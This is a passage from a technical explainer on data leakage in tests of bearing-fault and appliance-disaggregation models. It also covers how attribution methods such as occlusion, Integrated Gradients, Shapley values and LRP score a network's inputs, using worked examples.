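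Logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 51 numbers by a weight and adds up the results, beat this ceiling on fresh samples from its training bearings, which it could only have done by recognising those bearings. The researchers also trained a small decision tree, which applies at most three yes-or-no tests to a sample and so has little capacity to memorise bearings. The tree did worse than logistic regression in the leaky test but better on new bearings once the training set had at least four bearings. The simulation shows that a buyer who compares two models on leaky data may choose the worse one. It doesn't measure how common the problem is in real recordings, because it makes a bearing's identity a much stronger signal than the fault.

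### The same network on familiar and unfamiliar bearings

Earlier studies of real bearings found that accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to between 40 and 60 percent when researchers stopped using the same bearings for training and testing. But moving some bearings out of the training set leaves the network with fewer to learn from, which could lower its accuracy even if leakage had no effect. To avoid this problem, Vieira and colleagues trained one convolutional network, with about 172,000 weights, and changed only the recordings they tested it on.

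With the Case Western (CWRU) data, the researchers trained each network on only three recordings, all made at the same motor load. Each recording was of a different bearing, one with a fault in the inner ring, one with a fault in the outer ring and one with a faulty ball, and the pits were all the same width. They repeated this for each of the 12 combinations of four loads and three widths. They then tested each network on its own three bearings at the other loads, and on bearings with pits of other widths. In this dataset, a different pit width always means a different bearing. Networks given raw vibration data had an average AUROC of 100 percent on the familiar bearings and 63.17 percent on the unfamiliar ones.

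Similar experiments used data from Paderborn University and the University of Ottawa. The table gives the average AUROC over the fault types. The envelope spectrum is computed from the signal and shows how often bursts of vibration repeat, so a pit that causes 108 bursts a second produces a peak at 108 Hz.

| Data and input | Unseen bearings | Training bearings in another condition | Held-back end of the training recordings |
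|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU, raw vibration | 63.17% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| CWRU, envelope spectrum | 63.89% | 99.79% | 100.00% |
| Paderborn, raw vibration | 54.25% | 86.88% | 98.56% |
| Paderborn, envelope spectrum | 76.98% | 87.79% | 100.00% |
| Ottawa, raw vibration | 87.25% | 90.23% | 99.88% |
| Ottawa, envelope spectrum | 87.34% | 93.79% | 99.88% |

The CWRU gap is the largest, but it does not measure leakage alone. The unseen bearings also had pits of a different width, which may produce a different signal. The network trained on only three recordings, so the 63 percent does not show how well a well-trained network could do. The 100 percent is more informative, because a network trained on one example of each fault could not plausibly have learned to recognize such faults in general, yet it made no mistakes in ranking.

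The Paderborn experiment is closer to real use because the damage came from accelerated wear rather than from cuts made by the researchers. It covers six healthy bearings, six with inner-ring damage and five with outer-ring damage. Engineers recorded each one 20 times under each of four combinations of speed and load. The network, using raw vibration data, did little better than guessing on unseen bearings. It reached 86.88 percent on familiar bearings under a new combination of speed and load, and 98.57 percent when only the recording was new. Changing the speed or load therefore makes the test harder, but much less so than changing the bearing.

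However, the researchers who published the Paderborn data reported 98.3 percent accuracy, apparently with separate bearings for training and testing. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce this result and do not explain the difference.

The Ottawa gap is much smaller, at 3 points for raw vibration and about 6 for the envelope spectrum. One reason is that the researchers replaced only the recordings of severe faults, at most a third of the test set, with leaked ones. The data are probably another reason. Engineers in Ottawa recorded each of 20 bearings when it was healthy, slightly damaged and badly damaged, so a network can't determine whether a bearing is damaged just by recognising it. The networks also trained on 12 bearings, compared with three in each CWRU run.

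Training on more bearings raised the average score on unseen bearings in the Ottawa and Paderborn data, even when the total number of training samples stayed the same. A supplier who advertises a million training samples should therefore say how many machines they came from. Artificially varying the training data may also help. In *Industrial Energy Disaggregation with Digital Twin-generated Dataset and Efficient Data Augmentation* (2025), the normalised error of models that estimate the power of factory equipment fell from 0.451 to 0.093 on scenarios outside their training data after the researchers varied that data with their own method.

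### What the network had learned to respond to

Vieira and colleagues also looked inside one of the CWRU networks, which they had trained on the narrowest pits at a single load. Its last layer multiplies a list of numbers, called features, by weights to identify each fault. They picked the 15 features with the largest weights for each fault and compared their values across all the recordings.

Recordings of the same bearing had nearly the same feature values at all four loads. For inner-ring and outer-ring faults, other bearings with the same fault often had quite different values, so those features were responding to the individual bearing more than to the fault. The features for ball faults were more consistent across bearings, but some bearings with other faults also activated them. This fits the network's AUROC on unseen bearings, which was 94.8 percent for the inner ring, 53.9 percent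 for the outer ring and 78.7 percent for balls. The evidence is a coloured plot of one network with very little training, and the inner-ring figure shows that a network can partly memorise its bearings and still learn something useful.

Most published work would not reveal the problem. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 that trained and tested on the same bearing dataset. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition, usually the load, and one did not report its method. None reported keeping the training and test bearings separate. Five papers reported a score of 100 percent, and all but one of the others reported at least 97 percent. The sample is small and ten of the papers came from one journal, but older reviews that Vieira and colleagues cite found much the same. According to one of these reviews, 40 of 41 studies using the CWRU data had designs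 open to this bias.

A near-perfect score on the CWRU dataset is therefore almost no evidence that a network can diagnose a bearing in a factory. A buyer who sees such a score should first ask which bearings were in the test set.

### Planning a test without leakage

The first step is to list everything in the data that could identify a unit, meaning a particular house, machine or component. For a bearing, the list might include its serial number, the sensor and its mounting, the recording date, the sampling rate and the other machines running nearby. For a house, it would include the appliances that are always on and the family's daily routine. Removing the house number from the file does not help, because a steady 90 watts at night may identify the house just as well.

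This is also the time to check the labels, because no way of splitting the data can correct a test with wrong labels. Ombiro compared the REFIT documentation with the measurements and found that one channel labelled as a fridge was on for 0.22 percent of the time, at about 1,000 watts.

The second step is to split by unit, so that no house, machine or component appears in both the training and the test data. The right unit depends on the intended use. A network that will go into new homes needs a test on homes it has not seen. A network that stays on one pump for years needs a test on unseen bearings at least, because mechanics will replace the pump's bearings. If the factory has no record of which bearing was in place, Vieira and colleagues suggest splitting by sensor. They warn that one sensor can pick up vibration from a neighbouring bearing, so it is safer to split by groups of nearby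 sensors, or by whole machines if there are enough of them.

Some datasets make it very difficult to test a network on machines it has never seen. CWRU has many faulty bearings but only two healthy ones, at opposite ends of the motor, so for their main evaluation Vieira and colleagues had to train on healthy recordings from one end and test on those from the other. The simulated C-MAPSS data include separate test engines, but an engineer can still cause leakage when choosing between designs by cutting the training engines' histories into windows and shuffling them between training and validation sets. SWaT covers only one water plant, so nobody can use it to test how an alarm would work at another.

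Overlapping windows make a random split especially misleading. In sequence-to-point learning, for example, neighbouring windows share 598 of their 599 readings, so a random split leaves almost every test window with a near-copy in the training set.

The third step is to fit all preprocessing on the training data alone. Engineers often rescale readings by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. If they calculate the average and spread from the whole dataset, information about the test houses gets into training. The same applies to filling gaps, choosing which measurements to use, and making altered copies of recordings to enlarge the training set. Scaling by a fixed constant, as CamAL does when it divides every reading by 1,000, does no harm because the constant does not depend on the test houses.

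Tuning is the easiest part of this step to get wrong. An engineer who tries 50 designs and reports the best test score has used the test set to choose the design. The engineer should choose using a third group of units and leave the test units untouched until the end. Vieira and colleagues had too few bearings for this, so they tuned on a few splits and measured performance on 100 others. They acknowledge that some of the same bearings appeared in both stages. Repeating the split 100 times also adds no new bearings to the original 17. Their Paderborn scores varied by 13 to 20 points from split to split, so any single result from so few bearings should be treated with caution.

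### Why most alarms can still be false

The last step is to report error rates that do not depend on how common faults are. Accuracy does depend on it. If p is the share of bearings with a fault, then

accuracy = p × detection rate + (1 − p) × (1 − false-alarm rate).

Like the models that never detected a microwave, a program that never raises an alarm can have high accuracy. It would be 99 percent accurate in a factory where 1 percent of bearings are faulty. Vieira and colleagues therefore treat each kind of fault as a separate yes-or-no question and report the detection rate and false-alarm rate for each. They also report the AUROC, which covers every alarm threshold and does not change with the share of faulty bearings.

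These rates still need translating into work orders, as in the earlier example with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. After tuning, the best Paderborn network had an AUROC of about 90 percent for inner-ring faults on unseen bearings, which sounds respectable. At the threshold where it caught 90 percent of these faults, it also raised false alarms on 24 percent of the recordings without one. Suppose a company has 10,000 bearings and 100 of them have an inner-ring fault. The network catches 90 of the 100. It also flags 24 percent of the 9,900 sound ones, which is 2,376. The share of alarms that are real is

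90 / (90 + 2,376) ≈ 3.6 percent.

Mechanics would open about 27 bearings for every fault they found, and they would probably stop taking the alarms seriously long before the tenth.

The calculation is only a rough guide, because some of the Paderborn recordings without an inner-ring fault had an outer-ring fault instead. The false-alarm rate on healthy bearings could be higher or lower. At 90 percent detection, the false-alarm rate was 60 percent for outer-ring faults in the Paderborn data and 6.5 percent for inner-ring faults in the Ottawa data. At 6.5 percent, the imaginary company would get about 650 false alarms, and 12 percent of its alarms would be real. To make half of the alarms real at the same detection rate, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.9 percent.

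Such a network may still be useful where an engineer can easily check each alarm against the vibration record, but an alarm alone would be a poor reason to stop a production line.

### Moving an appliance detector to another house

NILM researchers have tested on unseen houses more often than bearing researchers have on unseen bearings, but performance still drops a lot in a new house. Garcia-Marrero, Petrone and Monmasson (2026), in *Lightweight and Scalable Transfer Learning Framework for Load Disaggregation*, attribute the drop to differences in the appliances, in how people use them and in what else is running in the house.

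Ombiro measured how much worse the older kinds of model perform in REFIT houses they have not seen. When samples from every house were in both the training and the test data, the best models had an overall F1 of 0.548, compared with the 0.447 mentioned earlier for unseen houses. F1 fell most for the dishwasher, from 0.512 to 0.224. The dishwasher model found 38 percent of the moments when a dishwasher was on in houses it had trained on, and 16 percent in unseen houses. F1 for the washing machine fell by only 0.058. Ombiro suggests that the models had learned the habits of particular households, which is plausible for dishwashers because some families run them every night and others at weekends.

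Unlike the bearing experiments, this comparison changes the training data as well as the test data. Models tested on unseen houses learn from fewer houses, which may explain some of the loss. The mixed test would still have misled anyone choosing a model, because for all five appliances the version that scored best with mixed houses was not the best on unseen ones. Ombiro also found that the choice of test houses accounted for about six times as much of the variation in scores as the choice of model. The kettle's F1 ranged from 0.229 to 0.591 between groups of three or four houses. A result from a single test house, such as the 15.5-watt error that Zhang and colleagues reported for sequence-to-point learning, could easily have been very different in another house.

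Neural networks have the same problem. *NILMBENCH2026* (Kuloor, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen models, most of them neural networks, on UK-DALE, REFIT and REDD, an American dataset of six homes. NILMFormer, a network designed to cope with changes in the general level of consumption, performed best on unseen UK-DALE data. The table compares its average error with that of a baseline that always predicts the appliance's average power.

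| Appliance (UK-DALE) | Same house: NILMFormer | Same house: baseline | Unseen house: NILMFormer | Unseen house: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 14.23 W | 42.91 W | 18.08 W | 43.60 W |
| Washing machine | 3.01 W | 49.44 W | 14.53 W | 31.88 W |
| Microwave | 4.72 W | 11.21 W | 17.39 W | 22.96 W |
| Kettle | 5.75 W | 34.50 W | 11.67 W | 37.86 W |

The baseline matters because houses differ in how much they use each appliance. NILMFormer's error rose from 6 to 46 percent of the baseline's for the washing machine, but only from 33 to 41 percent for the fridge, which behaves much the same in every house. These figures come from one test house, and the network for the unseen house had different training data, so they are only a rough estimate of how much the error grows.

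A network can also have a low average error in watts and still fail completely to detect when a machine is running. On an unseen REFIT house, NILMFormer's error for the washing machine was only 2.13 watts, against 22.80 for the baseline. But its F1 score for the same machine was 0.00, meaning it essentially never identified a wash correctly. If a machine rarely runs, a network can have a low average error by predicting nearly zero all week. Anyone testing a network for itemised bills should ask for both figures.

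In the same study, NILMFormer closely followed the fluctuating power of the television it had trained on, but missed the peaks of a television in another house. Kuloor and colleagues conclude that it had memorised the electrical pattern of one television. One plotted example cannot establish that, but the network's F1 for the unseen television was 0.19, lower than the baseline's 0.45, which gives little reason to think it had learned what televisions have in common.

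The networks did even worse on some appliances when tested in another country. After training on REDD, 13 of the 14 networks had an error of 61 to 64 watts for a REFIT dishwasher, not much better than the baseline's 72. Ten of the 14 had an F1 of 0.02 or less. When trained on REFIT and tested on REDD, NILMFormer had a dishwasher error of 15.74 watts, compared with 55.66 for the baseline. Kuloor and colleagues' own dishwasher figures therefore do not support their description of the loss in accuracy as symmetric. The choice of training houses seems to matter, perhaps because some training sets contain more typical dishwashers than others.

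More varied training data reduce the loss without removing it. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Ask for Any Appliance*, trained one network on seven datasets and tested it on two REFIT houses that were not in the training data. They scored it by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is high if the network finds most uses of an appliance with few false alarms. The score was 47.5 percent when the training data included four other REFIT houses, and 28.9 percent when they included no REFIT data. It rose from 28.9 to 34.2 percent when training also used REFIT meter readings with no record of which appliances were running. A supplier already has plenty of such readings.

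The alarm threshold did not transfer well either. Wang and colleagues replaced the usual threshold of 0.5 with one set for each appliance on separate data. This raised F1 by 11.3 points on UK-DALE, where the test covered a later period in the same houses, but lowered it by 6.4 points in the unseen REFIT houses. A supplier who tunes the threshold in a few trial homes may therefore worsen the results in other homes.

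Across all the test data, the network also estimated appliances' energy use at about two and a half times the true figure, and it attributed an average of 31.5 watts to appliances that were off. At that rate, an appliance that never ran would appear on the bill as using about 0.75 kilowatt-hours a day, more than many households use to boil water.

One remedy is to adapt the network to each home. Garcia-Marrero and colleagues keep the trained network fixed and learn only a short list of numbers for each appliance from a limited amount of labelled data in the new home. Collecting those labels usually requires a temporary submeter, which removes part of the convenience of using a single meter. If a supplier plans to adapt the network for customers, the test should include that step. The tester would give the network the same few days of labelled data from each test house and score it only on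 later days.

### What a clean split cannot show

When the data is split by unit, the network is tested on houses and machines that are new to it, but all the recordings still come from the past. The test therefore gives little evidence of how the network will handle the cases raised earlier, such as a home with a new heat pump or a motor at an untested speed. Holding back the most recent period as well as some of the units partly addresses this, as does testing at the extremes of speed and load that the factory expects. Neither can reproduce conditions that have not occurred yet, so somebody has to keep checking the network once it is in use.

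A new kind of appliance is harder to identify than a new model of a familiar one. Wang and colleagues removed microwaves from their training data, then tested whether the network could find them from a written description. It scored 13.2 percent, and 21.4 percent when it was also given ten recordings from other homes. For dishwashers it scored about 6 percent with or without the recordings, which were too short to contain a whole wash. Most NILM networks could not attempt this, because they have outputs only for the appliances in their training data. An unfamiliar appliance becomes part of the background, so a new car charger might mask a dishwasher's signal or be mistaken for an electric shower.

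The recordings themselves can be flawed even when the split is clean. Vieira and colleagues give the example of interference that appears in every recording of a faulty bearing but in no recording of a healthy one. Suppose engineers recorded all the healthy bearings in one week and all the faulty ones in the next, when a ventilation fan was running. A network could learn to detect the fan and would then get a perfect score on bearings it was not trained on, because the fan is also in the recordings of the faulty ones.

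The engineers could not expose the mistake by rearranging those recordings. They could prevent it by alternating healthy and faulty bearings on the same rig, or discover it by recording a few healthy bearings with the fan on. That requires them to suspect the fan. Otherwise, they need a way to find out which parts of the signal led the network to its answer.

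## Producing an explanation for one result

An attribution method takes one output of a network and scores each input reading by how much it contributed to that output. Engineers often draw the scores as a heatmap over the signal. If a network trained to detect bearing faults had learned to detect the ventilation fan instead, high scores at the fan's frequency might reveal the mistake before the network was installed in a factory.

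It is hard to judge such scores without already knowing how the output came about, so it helps to begin with a detector that anyone can follow. This one looks for a kettle coming on. It takes two successive meter readings, a and b, and outputs

f(a, b) = max(0, b − a − 1,500).

The output is the number of watts by which the jump from a to b exceeds 1,500, or zero if the jump is smaller. When the meter goes from 200 to 2,200 watts, the jump is 2,000 and the output is 500. Both readings affect the output, which rises with b and falls with a.

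Most attribution methods compare the real input with a reference input made up of neutral values. Zero watts for both readings is an obvious choice, and it makes the detector's output zero.

### Hiding part of the input

Occlusion is the simplest method. The engineer replaces part of the input with its reference value, runs the network again and sees how far the output falls:

score of reading i = f(x) − f(x with reading i replaced by its reference value)

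Hiding b leaves a at 200 and b at 0, so the output falls from 500 to 0 and b scores 500. Hiding a leaves a at 0 and b at 2,200, so the output rises from 500 to 700 and a scores −200. The scores add up to 300, although the original output is 500. The method doesn't guarantee that these totals match, because each comparison changes only one reading.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used occlusion on image networks. They slid a grey square across a photograph to see whether the network was responding to the object or its surroundings. The method needs only inputs and outputs, so a buyer can apply it to a product whose weights the supplier keeps secret. It takes one run for each hidden position, or 510 runs for a CamAL window if the engineer hides one reading at a time.

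The engineer must also decide how much to hide. A three-minute boil covers 30 six-second readings, and hiding one of them makes little difference because the other 29 still show the kettle. Hiding ten minutes might remove the toaster as well. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide on photographs and chose 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps.

Murray, Stankovic and Stankovic (2021) produced the first heatmaps for NILM in *Transparent AI*, using occlusion. The only earlier attempt they knew of to explain a NILM network was their own 2020 work, which drew the weights of the network's early layers. For the heatmaps, they trained a sequence-to-point network on washing machines in REFIT and applied it to a house from another dataset. They blanked out 50 consecutive readings, moved the blank along the window and recorded the network's estimate at each position. The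 estimate dropped sharply when the blank covered the moment the heating element came on.

Murray and colleagues' second example was a wash that the network had missed. Another appliance had come on near the end of the heating phase, and the estimate rose a great deal when they blanked out that appliance's signal, which suggests that the overlap had caused the miss. An engineer could respond by, for example, adding more overlapping appliances to the training data. They doubted that householders would easily understand the maps.

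### Adding up gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one reading changes slightly. Training software already calculates gradients, so they are easy to obtain, but they can be zero or close to it for a reading that matters. For example, if a detector already puts the probability that a kettle is on near 100%, another watt barely changes that output, even if it would be far lower without the kettle's power use.

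Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this by adding up the gradients along a straight route from the reference input x′ to the real input x. Their method, Integrated Gradients, gives reading i the score

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

where α goes from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the real one.

For the kettle, the route starts at (0, 0), passes through points such as (100, 1,100) and ends at (200, 2,200). The jump at each point is 2,000α, so the output stays at zero until α reaches 0.75. Over the last quarter of the route, the gradient is −1 for a and 1 for b. The score is 200 × (−0.25) = −50 for a and 2,200 × 0.25 = 550 for b, which add up to 500. Integrated Gradients scores always add up to the difference between the real output and the reference output, because the small changes in output along the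 route add up to the whole change.

In practice, the computer replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. Each point requires one calculation forwards through the network and one backwards. Ten points would be too few for the kettle. Three of them would fall in the last quarter, giving scores of −60 and 660, which add up to 600 instead of 500. The researchers recommend checking the total and adding points if it is wrong. A buyer without access to the gradients would have to ask the supplier to do the calculation.

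### Sharing the credit

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley on how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. The calculation starts from the reference input and replaces its values with the real readings one at a time. A reading's Shapley value is the change in output when that reading is added, averaged over every possible order.

If a comes first, the output stays at 0, and b then raises it to 500. If b comes first, it raises the output to 700, and a then lowers it by 200. On average, a scores −100 and b scores 600. The general formula is

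φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of readings that leaves out i. |S| is the number of readings in the set, n is the total number of readings, and v(S) is the output when only the readings in S have their real values, minus the output for the reference input. The fraction is the chance that exactly the readings in S come before i in a random order.

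Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The scores must add up to the total. Readings with interchangeable effects must get equal scores, and a reading that never changes anything must score zero. If two models are added together, each reading's score for the combined model must equal the sum of its scores for the two models.

The drawback is that n readings form 2ⁿ sets, which is about a million for 20 readings and too many for any computer to try for CamAL's 510. Software such as SHAP, the most widely used package, tries a sample of the sets, so its scores include some sampling error. Like occlusion, the method works without access to the weights.

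Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can divide credit among a model's inputs very differently, even though the credits add up to the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with zero as the reference for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it stays the smaller one as both rise proportionally from zero to their actual values. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have changed from zero to their actual values. They reasonably call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

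### Passing the output back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the numbers in the layer below, then divides each share again, until it reaches the readings. In the basic rule, a number xᵢ in one layer receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ] × Rⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects it to unit j in the next layer, and Rⱼ is the share that unit j has to pass down.

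The kettle detector has a single layer, with a weight of −1 for a and 1 for b. Their contributions are −200 and 2,200, which total 2,000. Reading a therefore gets −200/2,000 of the output, or −50, and b gets 550. Integrated Gradients happens to give the same scores.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only one forward pass and one backward pass, but the engineer must have access to every layer and choose a rule for each. The basic rule becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel, because it divides by a number close to zero. A common version adds a small constant, ε, to the denominator. Batic, Stankovic and Stankovic (2024), in *Toward Transparent Load Disaggregation*, applied this version to sequence-to-point networks, setting ε to 0.1 for UK-DALE and 1 for the noisier REFIT data. They found that the quality of the explanations depended strongly on ε.

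The scores also depend on how the designer arranged the calculation. The kettle detector could subtract 1,500 from b first, replace any negative result with zero, and only then subtract a:

f(a, b) = max(0, max(0, b − 1,500) − a)

For non-negative readings, this gives the same output as the original. But the last step now combines 700 with −200, so LRP scores b at 700 and a at −200. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values would not change, because they depend only on how the output varies with the input.

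Sundararajan and colleagues used a similar pair of networks to argue against LRP. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that LRP's standard rules do not depend on the network's arrangement for certain types of network, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists LRP among the methods that fail this requirement. The kettle calculation shows that the basic rule can fail the requirement even in a very small network.

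### Using the last feature maps

A class activation map (CAM) is available almost for free in networks like CamAL, which average each of their final feature maps over the window before the output step. If Aₖ(t) is the value of map k at moment t and wₖ is the weight that the output step gives to that map, then

CAM(t) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(t).

The average of CAM(t) over the window, plus a constant, is the number that the network converts into a probability. Suppose a tiny network has two final maps covering four moments, (0, 3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), with weights of 2 and −0.5. The class activation map is (−0.5, 5.5, −0.5, −0.5), and its average is 1.0, which is positive only because of the second moment.

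Grad-CAM extends the idea to convolutional networks that do not end in this way. It replaces each output weight with the average gradient of the output y with respect to that feature map:

αₖ = (1/T) Σₜ ∂y/∂Aₖ(t)

Grad-CAM(t) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(t))

T is the number of moments in the map. The calculation needs access to the last convolutional layer and takes one forward pass and one backward pass. It sets negative values to zero, so the map does not show evidence against the appliance.

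Neither map scores the individual meter readings. Each number in the last layer depends on a wide stretch of the input, so a bright patch at 14:10 may reflect something that happened minutes earlier or later. The maps can show roughly where to look, but not which jump in power mattered.

A sequence-to-point network outputs the power at one moment, so a wash of 1,024 readings needs about a thousand separate explanations, whichever method the engineer uses. Batic and colleagues combine them by giving more weight to the middle of each heatmap and then averaging the highest 40 percent of the scores at each reading. The combined heatmap is much easier to read, but it also depends on the weighting and the 40 percent cutoff.

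### The reference input is a choice

With zero watts as the reference, the methods give the kettle readings quite different scores:

| Method | Score of a | Score of b | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −200 | 500 | The effect of removing one reading and keeping the other |
| Integrated Gradients | −50 | 550 | The effect of each reading as both grow steadily from zero |
| Shapley values | −100 | 600 | The effect of adding each reading, averaged over both orders |
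| LRP, original arrangement | −50 | 550 | Each reading's share of the sum inside the detector |

None of these scores is wrong, because people who use different methods are asking different questions about the same calculation. Occlusion suits an engineer who wants to know what would have happened if the first reading had been zero, but not one who wants to divide the whole output between the readings. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a reference input and other settings. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean the same ranking).

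The choice of reference can matter more than the choice of method. A house rarely draws zero watts, so an engineer might use 200 watts, the level just before the kettle came on, as the reference for both readings. Reading a then equals its reference, so hiding it changes nothing, and it stays constant along the route that Integrated Gradients follows. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values now all score reading a at 0 and reading b at 500.

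The detector's output would be zero if the first reading had been 700 watts or more. That reading has a score of zero in the heatmap only because it equals the value chosen for comparison. Anyone who saw the heatmap might wrongly conclude that the detector ignores the first reading and responds whenever the meter reaches 2,200 watts.

Both references are reasonable. Zero watts suits asking how the output differs from that of a house using no electricity, while 200 watts suits asking what changed when the kettle came on. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. They warn that a low output is not enough, because an almost invisible alteration can stop the network recognising a picture, and if that picture were the reference, the scores would partly reflect the alteration. Their advice rules out some bad choices but allows both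 kettle references.

NILM researchers have not settled on a reference value either. Batic and colleagues criticise earlier occlusion work for setting readings to zero, since fridges, lights and other devices keep most houses well above that. In their own tests, they replace the hidden part of a signal with about 250 watts to represent this background use. Yet they consider zero a suitable reference for Integrated Gradients, because the method did very well in their tests on REFIT washing machines and dishwashers. The same objection applies there, because starting from zero means running the network on copies of the whole signal scaled to, for example, a tenth or half of its real power, and these may not resemble anything in the training data.

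Batic and colleagues' networks take readings from which the software has subtracted the average. In such data, an input of 0 stands for average power, so an engineer who wants zero watts as the reference has to convert it to the network's scale first. A buyer should ask which reference the supplier used, in watts, and see the heatmap recomputed with at least one other reference.

### The smallest change that would alter the answer

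A counterfactual explanation describes a different input that would have produced a different answer. The engineer looks for an input x* that is as close as possible to the real input x but falls on the other side of the decision:

minimise distance(x, x*), subject to f(x*) giving the other answer.

Suppose the supplier records a kettle whenever the detector's output is above zero. For no kettle to be recorded, the jump must shrink from 2,000 watts to 1,500. This could happen if b were 1,700 watts instead of 2,200, or if a were 700 instead of 200. Raising a to 450 and lowering b to 1,950 would also work.

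The smallest change depends on how the engineer measures distance. By straight-line distance, changing both readings is the smallest change, at about 354 watts against 500 for either of the others. All three are equal in total watts changed, and altering only one reading is smallest by number of readings changed. A counterfactual therefore requires the engineer to choose a measure of distance instead of a reference input.

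A supplier could easily explain the result to a householder by saying that the network would not have recorded a kettle if the jump in power had been 1,500 watts or less. The householder could check that against the meter data. For a real network, however, the smallest change that alters the result may be tiny, scattered adjustments to hundreds of readings, which no appliance could produce and which would mean nothing to a householder. Engineers can limit the search to realistic changes, such as removing a whole appliance run or lowering one peak in a vibration spectrum. The search takes many runs of the network and may not find the smallest change.

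### When sensors move together

A failing pump in a water works can change the flow, the pressure and the level in the next tank, so a network can detect the same event in several ways. Occlusion, which scores a sensor by how much the output changes when its reading is replaced with a reference value, can miss sensors that duplicate each other. Suppose an alarm outputs the larger value from two identical sensors, both reading 5, and the reference value is zero. Hiding either sensor leaves the output at 5, so occlusion gives both a score of zero, although the output depends on nothing else. Shapley values give each sensor 2.5.

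If the output is instead the smaller of the two, hiding either sensor brings it down to zero, so occlusion gives each one the full 5. A low occlusion score is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores a sensor, especially in a plant with backup sensors.

Hiding one sensor can also create a state that the plant never enters, such as an open valve and a running pump with no flow. The network had no such examples in training, so its output may be meaningless. Shapley values have the same problem, because the software combines real and replacement values in many ways. There are two common ways to define the output when only the sensors in a set S are known:

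v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest)

v(S) = average of f(X), given that X_S = x_S

Here x_S stands for the real values of the known sensors, and X for values from the plant's records. The marginal version, on the first line, fills in the hidden sensors without regard to the known ones. The conditional version, on the second line, fills them in using only values that go with those of the known sensors.

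The marginal and conditional versions can lead to different conclusions about whether the network uses a sensor. For example, a network might output the reading of sensor 1 and ignore sensor 2, which always gives the same reading. If both sensors read 5 today and 3 on average, today's output is 2 above average, and the explanation divides that difference between the sensors. The marginal version assigns all 2 to sensor 1. The conditional version assigns 1 to each sensor, even though the network ignores sensor 2, because knowing either reading is enough to know the output.

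Sarpong and Commey report that researchers disagree about which version to prefer. The marginal version seems better for an engineer checking what a network uses, as long as the mixed inputs are not too strange. An operator looking for a fault may get more from the conditional version, which keeps to states that occur in the plant. Neither version can establish the physical cause. If a stuck valve lowers the pressure and the network responds to the pressure, a correct explanation will point to the pressure sensor rather than the valve.

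### Grouping the readings first

In *ShaTS*, Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025) calculate Shapley values for groups of related readings. They tested the method on a network that detects attacks in the SWaT water-treatment data from ten-second windows of readings. Seven of the 51 sensors and actuators never changed, and the other 44 supply 69 numbers a second, or 690 per window. Ordinary SHAP scores each of the 690 numbers and leaves the engineer to add up the scores for each device. ShaTS applies the same Shapley formula to groups instead of individual readings, hiding or revealing a whole group at once.

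With ShaTS, an engineer can group the readings by moment, device or treatment process. The plant has six processes, so the software can try all 32 combinations of the other five for each one. With 44 devices, each has almost nine trillion combinations of the others, so the researchers sampled up to 880. ShaTS fills in the groups left out of a combination from 500 stored windows and averages the results.

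The network detected 21 of the 28 attacks in the test data. The researchers then checked whether the group with the highest score was one that the attackers had targeted:

| Highest score went to | ShaTS | Ordinary SHAP, added up afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An attacked device | 14 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| An attacked process | 19 of 21 | 8 of 21 |

In one attack on a single sensor, ShaTS assigned that sensor 91.7 percent of the credit, compared with 17.8 percent for SHAP. Grouping by moment also worked well in the nine attacks whose start or end fell within the test data. As an attack began, the high scores appeared at the latest seconds of the window, where the abnormal readings were. In most of the settings tested, ShaTS took less than a second per window, which matters because the plant records new data every second.

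A concentrated score can still point to the wrong device. In an attack on a pump and a tank-level sensor, ShaTS gave 88 percent of the credit to a different pump in the same process. An operator would have inspected the wrong machine, though in the right part of the plant. The network may have responded to that other pump as a side effect of the attack, in which case the explanation was accurate. Comparing scores with the attacked device cannot distinguish this case from an inaccurate explanation, so it does not establish whether a heatmap is faithful to the network.

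The comparison may also exaggerate the benefit of grouping. SHAP estimated 690 scores from 3,428 combinations, about five per score, so its scores were probably rough. About 12 percent of the stored windows came from attacks, so neither method compared alarms with purely normal operation. The researchers also divided the record into stretches of 1,000 seconds and used the last fifth of each for testing, so the network could have trained on one part of an attack and been tested on another. A new kind of attack might be harder to detect and explain.

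### Comparing an alarm with similar normal states

Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, choose a new reference for every alarm. To score one sensor, their software searches the records of normal operation for the three windows in which the other sensors behaved most like they do now. It replaces the sensor's readings with those from each of the three windows and averages the fall in the alarm score:

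score of sensor j = (1/K) Σₖ [f(W) − f(W with sensor j taken from normal window k)]

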